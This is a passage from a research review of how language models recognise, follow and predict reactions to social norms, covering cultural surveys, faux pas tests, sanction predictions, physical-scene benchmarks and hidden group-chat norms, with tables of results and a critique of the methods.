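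Changing the prompt to ask directly how appropriate the behaviour was in a society, without mentioning an average, led to the same conclusions. Prompts in the local language helped somewhat, but no model could reproduce the differences that the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States.

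The human averages are imperfect too, because about 70% of the respondents were students and the samples did not represent whole nations. However, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

### Advice that breaks a local norm

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what to bring to a dinner than to ask it to rate a behaviour from −2.5 to 2.5, so norms come up, if at all, in its advice. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, compared models' advice on 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme with the advice of its guest panels. They mention that Danes generally avoid small talk on public transport but find it perfectly fine when the train is late, a norm that would be hard to capture in a rating.

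GPT-5 scored 0.52 for agreement with the panels, and the best model, a small one from the French company Mistral, scored 0.57. These scores are better than they look, because even a list identical to the panel's would normally score only 0.75. Half of the score is the number of matching recommendations divided by the total number from the model and panel combined, which is normally 0.5 for identical lists. The measure also penalises long answers, because every suggestion that the panel did not discuss lowers the score. The small model wrote shorter answers than the larger Mistral model, which may partly explain why it scored highest.

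*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) looked for violations directly. It sorts norms by where and to whom they apply, by what they govern (behaviour, belief or language), by whether they describe or prescribe, and by whether law or custom enforces them. Its most useful distinction is between norms that hold among people and norms that people expect an AI system to keep in conversation. For example, a chatbot can give a guest bad advice about how much food to leave on the plate, which concerns a norm among people, or it can break a conversational norm itself by being rude to the guest.

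The norms came from an existing collection of etiquette from many countries. According to that collection, guests in Sudan should arrive on time, or at most five to ten minutes late, while in Chile it is acceptable to arrive slightly late for a social gathering. In Egypt, a guest who leaves a little food on the plate shows appreciation of the host's generosity, so a chatbot that recommends finishing everything would be encouraging a violation. The test had four steps:

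1. A program wrote 40 prompts for each norm. They varied in what the user wanted, in how the norm came up, and in whether they named the country. In some, the user openly broke the norm. In others, the model needed to know a norm that nobody had mentioned. Some had nothing to do with the norm and served as controls.
2. The model under test replied.
3. A model judge picked out the norms that were relevant to the prompt.
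4. A second model judge decided whether the reply violated any of them.

Cheng and colleagues ran this on three models in May and June 2025. The table gives the percentage of violations.

| Model | Norms among people, country not named | Norms among people, country named | Norms for AI, country not named | Norms for AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
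| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

All three models violated norms less often for Western countries, such as the United States, Britain and Sweden, than for China or South Korea. Only Gemini did much better when told the country. This is surprising, because a model often can't tell which norm applies without knowing the country. For example, if a user asks how to behave at a dinner without saying that it is in Cairo, the model can't know that it shouldn't recommend finishing all the food on the plate.

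These rates are provisional because no human experts checked the judges. A judge that shares the models' oversimplified view of other cultures could miss the same violations. *CuBEs* (2026), a later project that tests models' behaviour in different cultural settings, treats finding a judge that agrees with annotators from different cultures as its most critical step.

Some prompts come close to testing whether a model notices a violation unprompted, since the user breaks a norm and never asks about it. But the scoring does not reward noticing. For norms among people, the second judge checks only whether a reply encourages, validates or justifies a violation. If a user mentions that he plans to arrive an hour late for dinner in Khartoum and asks which flowers to bring, a model that recommends roses and does not mention the lateness could pass.

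## Recognising a social blunder and predicting how people react

Whether a remark is acceptable can depend on what the people present know. A *faux pas* is a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses someone, usually because the speaker did not know or had forgotten some fact. In the late 1990s, psychologists developed a test of whether people recognise such blunders, first for adults with brain damage and then for autistic children. Since 2023, researchers have also given it to language models.

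### The guest who dislikes apple pie

*How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) gives the example of a guest who tells his hosts that he likes every cake except apple pie, not knowing that they have baked him one. The remark would have been harmless if they had made a cheesecake. What the guest believes also matters, so there are four cases.

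| What the hosts baked | What the guest believes | What the remark amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | He has no idea what they baked | A blunder |
| Apple pie | He has seen the pie | An insult, or a joke between friends |
| Cheesecake | He has no idea what they baked | Small talk |
| Cheesecake | He thinks they baked an apple pie | An insult that the hosts may not notice |

The guest says the same words in all four cases, so a reader who looked only at the words would have to judge them all alike. By also checking the cake, the reader could tell the first case from the third, but to tell a blunder from an insult, the reader must keep track of what the guest knows.

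In the children's version of the test, each story comes with four questions. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them, but Jill has just bought them. The reader must say whether anyone said something they should not have, what it was, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The remaining question checks that the reader followed the story. Children aged 9 to 11 answer all four questions correctly for 8.2 out of 10 stories on average. The test also includes similar control stories with no blunder.

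### Early models missed blunders or saw them everywhere

Shapira and colleagues gave 14 models the 10 blunder stories and 10 control stories from the children's test. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Blunders recognised (of 10) | Control stories recognised as harmless (of 10) | Blunder stories with all four answers right (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 10 | 3 |
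| GPT-3 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 0 | 2 |

No model got more than four of the blunder stories entirely right. Of the five models, Flan-T5-large recognised the most blunders, but it failed on every control story, so it probably answered yes almost regardless of the story. ChatGPT and GPT-3 never reported a blunder in a control story but missed about half of the real blunders. With only 10 stories of each kind, small differences between models mean little.

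The second question, about what the person should not have said, has no right answer in a control story. Every model except ChatGPT picked out a harmless sentence or made one up. GPT-3 did so in all 10 control stories, even though it had correctly answered that nobody had said anything wrong. ChatGPT avoided this error because the chat included its earlier answers. Evidently, a question that assumes a violation can lead a model to report one that it would not otherwise report.

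GPT-4 did little better later that year. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested it on 44 newer stories, half of them controls. GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions correctly, but it got all four of a story's questions right for only 27% of the stories. A model that always gave the most common answer would have scored 30%.

### Why GPT-4 would not say what Lisa knew

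In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, tested in April 2023, matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, irony, hints, and stories about lies and misunderstandings. It did worse than people only on the faux pas test, where it scored about 60%, compared with about 90% for people. LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model that was the weakest overall on the other tests, scored almost perfectly on the faux pas test.

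These scores depend entirely on the question about the speaker's knowledge. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it often replied that the story did not make this clear. The story indeed never mentions what Lisa knew, but people infer that she didn't know, because a friend would be unlikely to insult new curtains on purpose.

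Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to work out what Lisa knew, might see several possibilities without ranking them, or might identify the most likely one but be too cautious to state it. To test these, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation. They suggest that its caution may have come from training to avoid making things up.

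However, the right answer to the new question was always that the speaker probably didn't know, so a model that always assumes ignorance would also score perfectly. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one story, Jeremy parks his new, bright green car outside the office, and his colleague Sophie arrives.

- *Blunder.* She says that the ugliest car she has ever seen is parked out front.
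- *Neutral.* She says that her alarm clock is broken.
- *Knowledge implied.* She says that she would love to go for a ride after work.

Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4 answered more often that the speaker didn't know in the blunder version, and more often that the speaker knew in the version where the remark implied it. Nearly half of its answers to the neutral version were that it could not tell. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge, so its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

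The researchers also asked whether anyone in these stories had said something they should not have. This is a closer test of noticing a violation than the question about knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that reported an offensive remark.

| | Blunder | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
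| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

By late 2023, GPT-4 caught every blunder in these six stories and raised about as many false alarms as people did. Its low score on the original test does not mean it failed to notice offensive remarks.

People reported an offence in only 84% of the blunder stories, perhaps because some readers excused the blunder rather than overlooked it. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* describes a similar pattern on the original stories. A sizeable minority of participants said that the speaker had done nothing wrong *because* he didn't know, although they could usually point to the hurtful remark when asked. The answer key counts this response as a miss.

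### A much higher score from the same year

Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues report in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) that GPT-4 scored 92% on the adult version of the test, in both English and German. Adults scored 95% in an earlier study. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the researchers collected GPT-4's answers in November 2023, so the high score does not come from a newer generation of models.

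The prompts probably explain much of the difference from the 60% that Strachan and colleagues found. Holl-Etten and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes. In the earlier study, asking GPT-4 which answer was more likely was enough to remove its errors.

Lenient scoring of hedged answers probably explains less. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave points for correct answers even if they contained words such as "maybe", and counted the hedges separately. GPT-4 hedged in 36% of its English answers and 42% of its German ones. But when Strachan and colleagues rescored their own data to accept any answer that mentioned ignorance as a possibility, GPT-4's score barely rose, so many of its answers must have indicated only that the story was unclear.

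Differences in scoring matter more for the comparison with the 27% in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, which counts a story as correct only if all four answers are right. A model that gets each answer right 74% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all four right in about 30% of stories (0.74⁴). Holl-Etten and colleagues gave a point for each correct answer, up to six per story, but only if GPT-4 had first recognised the blunder. Their totals imply that if all six answers had to be right, GPT-4's English score would have been between 51% and 88%, depending on how its errors were spread across the stories.

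Even the lower end of that range is well above 27%. The prompt does not explain the gap, because *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* also told models to choose the most probable answer when in doubt, so the remaining explanations are the stories and the answer format. The newer stories may be harder. In one, an interviewer remarks that a candidate could have asked for a much higher salary, without noticing that the candidate is sitting on a couch in the same room. GPT-4 also had to answer yes or no without explanation, which gave it no room to reason through what each character knew.

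GPT-4's training data might also have included the published stories and answers, but there is little sign that this made much difference. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories following the same pattern, and GPT-4 did not do reliably worse on them than on the originals. It also did as well in German as in English, although its training data probably contained far less about the test in German.

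Holl-Etten and colleagues report scores only for the blunder stories, so a model that objected to everything would lose no points. The test also has ten control stories, but without results for them, readers can't tell how often GPT-4 found fault with harmless conversations.

They also used a second test in which some hurtful remarks are blatant and others subtle. In a blatant one, Kate greets a friend after five years by saying that the friend's face has more lines than she remembered. GPT-4 found 9 or 10 of the 10 blatant remarks but only 3 or 4 of the 10 subtle ones. Its total was close to that of adults, who also miss many of the remarks, so the total alone doesn't show how much GPT-4 relied on openly rude wording.

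### Newer models on related tests

All of these answers date from 2023. Models have since improved at keeping track of what a character doesn't know, which the question about Lisa's curtains requires. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to predict where someone with outdated information would look for an object. GPT-5 gave the right container a probability of nearly 100% in every version, while GPT-4o averaged only 43% in one version and about 77% in others.

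In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, are less affected by changes in the wording of theory of mind problems. They think these models find the right answer more reliably but have not acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because models must list every relevant belief each character holds, so they cannot pass by guessing one answer. It uses 895 stories, including some about faux pas. Models also had to label each belief, for example by who had access to the information. The best score for listing beliefs was 62%, on a measure that penalises both omissions and wrong entries. The best score for labelling was 86%, and models had particular trouble with who could know what. The researchers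 used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce the answer key, and chose it after comparing several candidates with human annotations of 21 stories.

These results make it likely that current models would do better than GPT-4 on the question about Lisa's curtains. They are weaker evidence of whether the models would notice subtle insults or avoid flagging harmless remarks.

### Who reacts to a violation, and how

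The hosts with the apple pie could tell the guest what they have baked, complain about him after he leaves, or quietly serve something else. People also have shared expectations about such reactions, called *metanorms*, which cover who will or should enforce a norm, and how.

Rai and colleagues released NormReact, a set of 450 everyday violations, to test whether models know these expectations. Cristina Bicchieri, the philosopher whose account of norms the first section described, is a co-author. The scenarios originally came from Reddit, and in one a man wears his brother's underwear. At least three of 871 survey participants judged each scenario. They said how the violator and any observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The observers were family and close friends, coworkers and acquaintances, or strangers.

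Six models answered the same questions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. The last row of the table gives their average F1 score for predicting whether observers would impose a sanction. Sanctions here include gossip, avoiding the person, confrontation and reports to an authority. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses sanctions that people expect or predicts ones they don't.

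| | Family and close friends | Coworkers and acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers: do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| People's answers: confront the violator | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Models' average F1 for sanctions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

People expected strangers to disapprove the most but do the least about it. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the feelings they attributed to strangers, compared with 47% for family and close friends. Strangers often lack the standing to intervene, and telling off someone you don't know can itself break a norm.

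The models expected more action than people did, predicting gossip and verbal confrontation too often for all three kinds of observer. GPT-OSS and the three closed models did, however, shift towards inaction for strangers. The open-weight models' figures for gossip among coworkers and acquaintances exceeded people's by up to 66%. When asked what observers *should* do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

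Models also portrayed observers as more detached from the violator than people did. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the feelings that people attributed to the violator's family and close friends, but only 4% to 11% of those that the models attributed to them. Family and friends may be embarrassed on the violator's behalf or feel they should have prevented the act. A relative who feels ashamed may try to repair the damage, and the models would tend to miss this response.

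The falling F1 scores are weaker evidence than they look. The paper gives two sets of averages, and the other set has 0.69 for family and close friends and 0.56 for coworkers and acquaintances. F1 also tends to fall when the predicted event becomes rarer. A program that always predicted a sanction would score 0.88 if sanctions followed 78% of violations, roughly what people expected for family, but only 0.57 if they followed 40%, roughly what people expected for strangers. Much of the drop could therefore come from the measure. The excess of gossip and confrontation in the models' answers is better evidence of a bias.

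Averages also hide differences between models. For strangers, Llama 4 Scout caught 96% of the reactions that people expected, but 31% of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 73%, and 20% of its predictions were wrong. These figures are well above the average for strangers' actions, so they are probably for strangers' feelings. The two models have similar F1 scores, but Llama tends to expect too much condemnation and Claude too little.

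### Too much punishment is not a false alarm

Suppose a diner leaves a restaurant without paying, and a stranger at the next table sees it. A model that predicts the stranger will confront the diner may well be wrong about the stranger, even though it correctly recognises that the diner broke a norm. If it condemned a diner who left because of a fire, it would be making a different mistake, seeing a violation where there was none. A model can make either mistake without the other, so testing whether it recognises violations does not show whether it expects too much punishment.

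NormReact gives some evidence that models can recognise a social blunder without accurately predicting how people react to it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the wrongness of the scenarios much as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them less wrong. Yet Rai and colleagues report that all six models tended to over-predict sanctions. The open-weight models also rated the scenarios as more wrong than people did, so their error in predicting sanctions is harder to separate from their error in judging wrongness.

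The models also seem to move too quickly from disapproval to punishment. In people's answers, sanctions became gradually more likely as the observers' feelings grew stronger, but several models treated a sanction as almost certain once the feelings were moderately strong. Rai and colleagues suggest that online text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, or that later training may reward clear condemnation of bad behaviour, but they did not test either explanation.

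This error could mislead someone who asks a chatbot how coworkers will take an awkward remark. The chatbot might recognise the blunder but tell the person to prepare for gossip or a confrontation when most coworkers would let it pass.

The survey participants said how they expected observers in American society to react, but nobody watched real observers respond to these violations. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If the participants did so here, real observers would be even more lenient than the survey suggests, and the models' predictions would be further from real reactions.

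## Norms in physical scenes, from clean mugs to personal space

The stories about blunders include every relevant fact in the text. A program that views a real kitchen through a camera has to detect for itself that a mug is dirty. It may miss a norm violation because it doesn't see what makes the action wrong or because it applies norms poorly, and a single percentage of correct answers doesn't show which.

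### Which mug?

Someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug. Of the three nearby, one is clean and two hold leftover coffee. If the speaker is serving drinks, they want the clean one, but if they are tidying up after an event, they probably mean the dirty ones. The listener has to infer this from the task and an unstated norm. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a collection of 9,000 questions built around such requests. Each question describes in text a setting, five to eight objects and usually a task, and the model must pick the object the speaker means.

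The questions fall into nine categories of 1,000 questions each. Three concern clean and dirty things: serve with clean items, cook with clean tools, and clean what is dirty. Two concern not using decorative items and not cleaning items that are in use. Another two give priority to hazards, such as a broken plate, either during cleaning or in general. In the last two, norms conflict because a hazard competes with a dirty item, or a dirty item on a library floor competes with the books.

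To check their own answers, the researchers showed 120 handwritten scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes. A program then varied the objects and settings in those scenes to produce the 9,000 questions, which nobody checked separately. Even on the 51 scenes, people were far from unanimous. They could choose several objects, and across all nine categories, half of their answers included only the expected object, a third included it along with others, and the rest left it out.

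Ten of the twelve models were small open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of these and for the two OpenAI models. In the formal code, every object has a number and a list of its properties, so it is clear which mug an answer refers to.

| Model | Description only | Description and code | Description, code and list of norms |
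|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.5 | 46.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

The code made little difference on average, but the list of norms raised the average from 44% to 71%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models have a weak grasp of implicit norms, although most of the models can follow the norms once they are stated.

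The second half of this conclusion is well supported, but the first is doubtful. The list contains the rules behind the answer key, so it also tells a model how to settle scenes on which people disagreed. Without the list, GPT-4.1 scored 57%, which is not clearly worse than people did, since only half of their answers named the expected object and nothing else. This comparison is rough because people could choose several objects. A model may also know that people serve coffee in clean mugs but not use that knowledge when someone asks for "the mug". Asking it directly about serving coffee in a dirty mug would show whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

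Poor sight cannot explain any of the errors, because the text says outright which mugs are dirty.

### What to do next in a video

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real scenes filmed by people wearing cameras. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions on 1,077 clips and covers seven kinds of norm: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination, and making one's intentions clear. The model must choose the best next action for the person wearing the camera, choose the best reason for it, and then mark every action that would be sensible.

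In one clip, someone is stuck in the mud. The camera wearer could step in and help, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, take another route, or stand on dry ground and let the person hold on while pulling the boot free. The last is the right answer. Keeping one's distance is normally good manners, but it is wrong here because the person needs help.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model got both the action and the reason right. Some models received only the answer options, some a written description of the scene, and some the video without sound, at one frame per second. Always choosing the same option would score 25%.

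| | Options only | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8 | – | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | – |
| People | – | – | 92.4 |

A wrong answer here does not necessarily violate a norm. Calling out encouragement to the person in the mud is less helpful than lending an arm, but few people would call it wrong. The task of marking the sensible actions is a closer test of whether models can tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable, and it reverses their ranking. On a measure of overlap with the human answers, GPT-4o scored 60 with video and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46, while people scored 85. GPT-4o scored 56 from the options alone, so the video added little.

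After reading the models' written reasoning on 100 questions, Rezaei and colleagues attribute over 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. That split depends on their decision to count misreading the situation as a failure of norms. The wrong options also matter, because a program produced them by altering the scene and writing down what would be right in the altered version. In the example from their instructions, a pet owner should keep the dog on a leash, but a blind person should let the guide dog lead. A model that mistakes one scene for the other will find an answer that fits its mistake. In one clip from a gym, Gemini 1.5 Pro misidentified the exercise as a leg press and chose to support the lift, which would have been a sound choice if someone had been doing a leg press.

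Models may also choose a wrong answer because it describes an action shown in the clip. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot that added such an option to 543 of these questions. GPT-4o and a Gemini model often chose it, and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated action did not have this effect.

### The same stories as text and as comic strips

Presenting the same story as text and as pictures measures the effect of sight more directly. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) did this in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, using 30 short stories about knocking before entering, littering, queuing, punctuality and giving up a seat to an elderly person. Each norm has six stories. In two of them people follow the norm, and in the others somebody breaks it and is met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. The sixth story adds a bystander who also scolds the people who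 said nothing. GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew each one as a four-panel comic strip.

Five models answered eight questions about every story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it. GPT-4o answered 98.75% correctly from the text (3 errors out of 240) and 92.5% from the pictures (18 errors). The five-model average was 95.3% from the text and 83.6% from the pictures. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 92% to 77%.

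Since the stories and questions stayed the same, the change from text to pictures must have caused most of the drop. Flaws in the pictures may explain part of it, along with weaknesses in the models. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that some strips did not show praise or the offer of a seat clearly, and a few could be read as a different story about a different norm. Two of the researchers produced the answer key. An outside reader who answered the questions about knocking agreed with it completely on the text and 96% of the time on the pictures, so the strips were slightly harder for that reader too.

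These high scores are consistent with the low ones on the video test, because the five norms are among the best known and the questions are explicitly about violations. The models were also less accurate on stories in which everyone kept the norm than on those with a violation. They may have reported violations where there were none, but this is uncertain because the scores combine all eight questions.

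### Social errors by a tabletop robot

Real conversations give fewer clues than comic strips. For the 2026 robotics paper *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues collected 403 videos of people talking with Jibo, a small robot that can speak, turn its head and body, and show pictures on a screen. Three trained students marked where Jibo behaved well and where it made a social error, meaning that it fell short of the user's expectations in a way that made it seem less socially able. These errors include interrupting and forgetting that the user has a dog, and not all of them break a norm.

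The researchers tested 18 models and settings. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the best at judging whether a segment contained an error, with 55% accuracy. Most were close to 50%, while people scored 77% on the same task. GPT-4o scored 50% both from the transcript alone and with images added.

GPT-4o may have missed some social errors because the relevant information never reached it, so it would be hasty to conclude that it cannot see them. Most of the evidence the students relied on was in the speech, which leaves less for images to add. The image-based models also received only 15 still frames per segment, too few to show a short pause or a quick glance, yet the students' most frequent category was the mechanics of conversation, such as turn-taking.

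Explaining a known error was easier. Lee and colleagues told the models that Jibo had made an error and offered five possible reasons. GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, chose the correct reason 55% of the time. People did so 63% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. The wrong reasons came from other conversations with different kinds of error, so a model could rule some out because they didn't fit the topic.

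### Missing the fact or failing to apply the norm

Suppose that a model looks at a photograph of the kitchen and hands a guest a dirty mug. Researchers can look for the cause by changing what they tell it:

- *Ask about the fact.* If the model replies that the mug is clean, it has not seen the coffee.
- *State the fact.* The researchers say which mugs hold old coffee, but not what to do about it. If the model now picks the clean one, it already knew the norm.
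- *State the norm.* They say that guests should get clean mugs, but not which mugs are clean. If the model now picks correctly, it could see the difference all along.
- *State both.* If it still hands over the dirty mug, neither poor sight nor ignorance of the norm is enough to explain the failure.

None of the four studies does all of this. SNIC always states the facts, so it can test how models use norms but not what they see. The comic strips test what models see, but no version states the norm. The video test includes written descriptions, but Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote them and may have left out the detail that mattered. The robot study adds images to a transcript but never describes them in words.

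*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closest, and it tested newer models. It placed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road to a bin or finding a friend's ball. The model could reach the goal with or without breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention. *NormAct* also gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of help, and the table shows how often the model then kept the norm.

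| What Gemini 3 Pro was told besides the goal | Norm kept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 24.5% |
| The relevant facts of the scene | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% |

Giving Gemini the facts alone helped almost as much as giving it the rule. In the road scene, for example, the researchers mentioned that a marked crossing was visible but not that one should use it. Gemini evidently knew many of the norms, since it followed them once it had the facts. It could also see much of what it needed, since the rule alone was usually enough. Its unaided failures came mostly from not treating something in view as a reason to act differently. Zhao and colleagues also say the main difficulty is picking out the relevant evidence, rather than general knowledge of norms.

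This reading is limited because some of the factual hints came close to stating the norm. Gemini's hint for the ball was to consider whether it should enter the bedroom. A model can also obey some rules, such as putting the mop back, without seeing much. The retrieved norms may have failed because they did not fit the scene, but nobody checked whether they fit.

The cause also seems to vary with the task. Across all three models, stating the rule raised compliance from 1% to 71% for staying out of private rooms, but only from 37% to 39% for using the crossing. Poor vision or navigation more likely explains the failures at the crossing. The study has no human scores, and some of its norms are debatable. For example, many people would take a friend's request to find a ball as permission to look in the bedroom.

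Stating the facts can help only if the model already knows the norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *NormGym* by inventing 50 arbitrary norms for a simulated community, such as avoiding a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. The models received everyone's position and actions as both symbols and pictures, and a red X marked anyone who broke the norm. The best of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. The models sometimes changed their behavior after receiving an X themselves, but learned little from seeing others get one.

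## Group chats whose rules nobody states

NormGym marked every offender with a red X, but people who join a group chat usually have to work out its rules. One group may joke about bad news, while another may expect members to look things up before asking. Newcomers learn the rules from what other members write and how they react when someone breaks one.

Two benchmarks test whether language models can do the same when nobody has mentioned a norm. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) has models write one message in a chat whose members follow a hidden norm. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts a model in an ongoing chat whose members react when it breaks the norm.

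All three researchers work for Humalike, which sells tools for making AI agents behave more like people. In its launch text, the company offers to give agents "the social intelligence they're missing", so it stands to gain from evidence that models lack social skills. However, it has published the LoSoNA scenarios, so others can check them.

### Writing the next message

LoSoNA has 38 scenarios, each a chat of 20 to 34 messages among colleagues, friends or students. A program wrote the chats, and the researchers selected them by hand. In two or three messages, someone follows the hidden norm, and most of the rest is ordinary talk. The last message calls for a reply that must either follow or break the norm.

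In one scenario, economics students comparing exam results respond to bad news with practical questions rather than sympathy. When Toby says he has failed, Farah asks which part went wrong. When Farah finds that she got only 42 on one paper, Elena asks her whether she used the wrong discount factor. Elena then learns that her own mark of 72 is really a 45. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, broke the norm by writing "That's rough, Elena." Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it by asking whether the marks for the separate parts had changed too.

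Other groups answer yes-or-no questions with a single word, deflect praise, or name a risk before agreeing to a plan. The models received one of four prompts, none of which stated the norm:

1. *No hint.* The model learns which member it is playing, reads the chat and writes that member's next message.
2. *Latest message.* The prompt adds that the model should reply only to the latest message and use the earlier ones to understand the situation.
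3. *Local habits.* The model should also use the earlier messages to understand the group's tone, relationships and habits.
4. *Possible norm.* The model should consider how the group tends to respond, and the prompt mentions that the chat may contain a repeated pattern or norm.

Each of eight models wrote three messages per scenario and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the norm and judged whether each message followed it. A model passed a scenario if at least two of its three messages followed the norm. The table shows the percentage of scenarios passed.

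| Model | No hint | Latest message | Local habits | Possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
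| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Average | 33.2 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 46.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for most of the rise in the average. The other six models together rose only from 30% to 34%. GPT-5.5 passed one more scenario with the hint than without it, and Mistral Medium 3.1 passed four fewer.

Each scenario counts for 2.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini's gain of 47.4 points is too large to be due to chance, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 32 to 63 points.

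### What the hint brought out

The last two prompts both tell the model to reply to the latest message and learn from the earlier ones. The main difference is that only the final prompt mentions a repeated pattern or norm. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 each passed 14 more scenarios with that prompt than with the one about local habits. Perhaps they interpreted "habits" as tone and vocabulary, and considered a rule about what to say only when the prompt suggested one.

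The hint does not name the norm or point to the messages that obey it, so a model that passes because of the hint must have found the norm in the chat. With the hint, Gemini passed 18 of the 24 scenarios it had failed without one, and it still passed the other 14. Gemini was evidently able to infer the norm and write a suitable reply in those 18 scenarios, but it did not do so without the hint.

Gemini may have recognised the norm from the start and ignored it, recognised it but given more weight to being kind to Elena, or not looked for a norm until the prompt mentioned one. The score is the same in all three cases, so it does not show that Gemini had recognised the norm from the start.

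In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories with two-choice questions. The model identified what characters knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the score without the reminder understated what the model could do, but that the improvement does not prove it already had all the knowledge it needed.

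Similarly, GPT-5.5's failure to improve does not prove that it cannot infer the norms. When Winiarek and colleagues told models to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the replies, scores could come close to the maximum. They left this prompt out of their results because it tests whether a model can copy a pattern on request rather than whether it notices one.

Probing an open-weight model's activations just before it replies could show whether they already contain the norm, without giving the model a hint.

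### Why 33% is not a general failure rate

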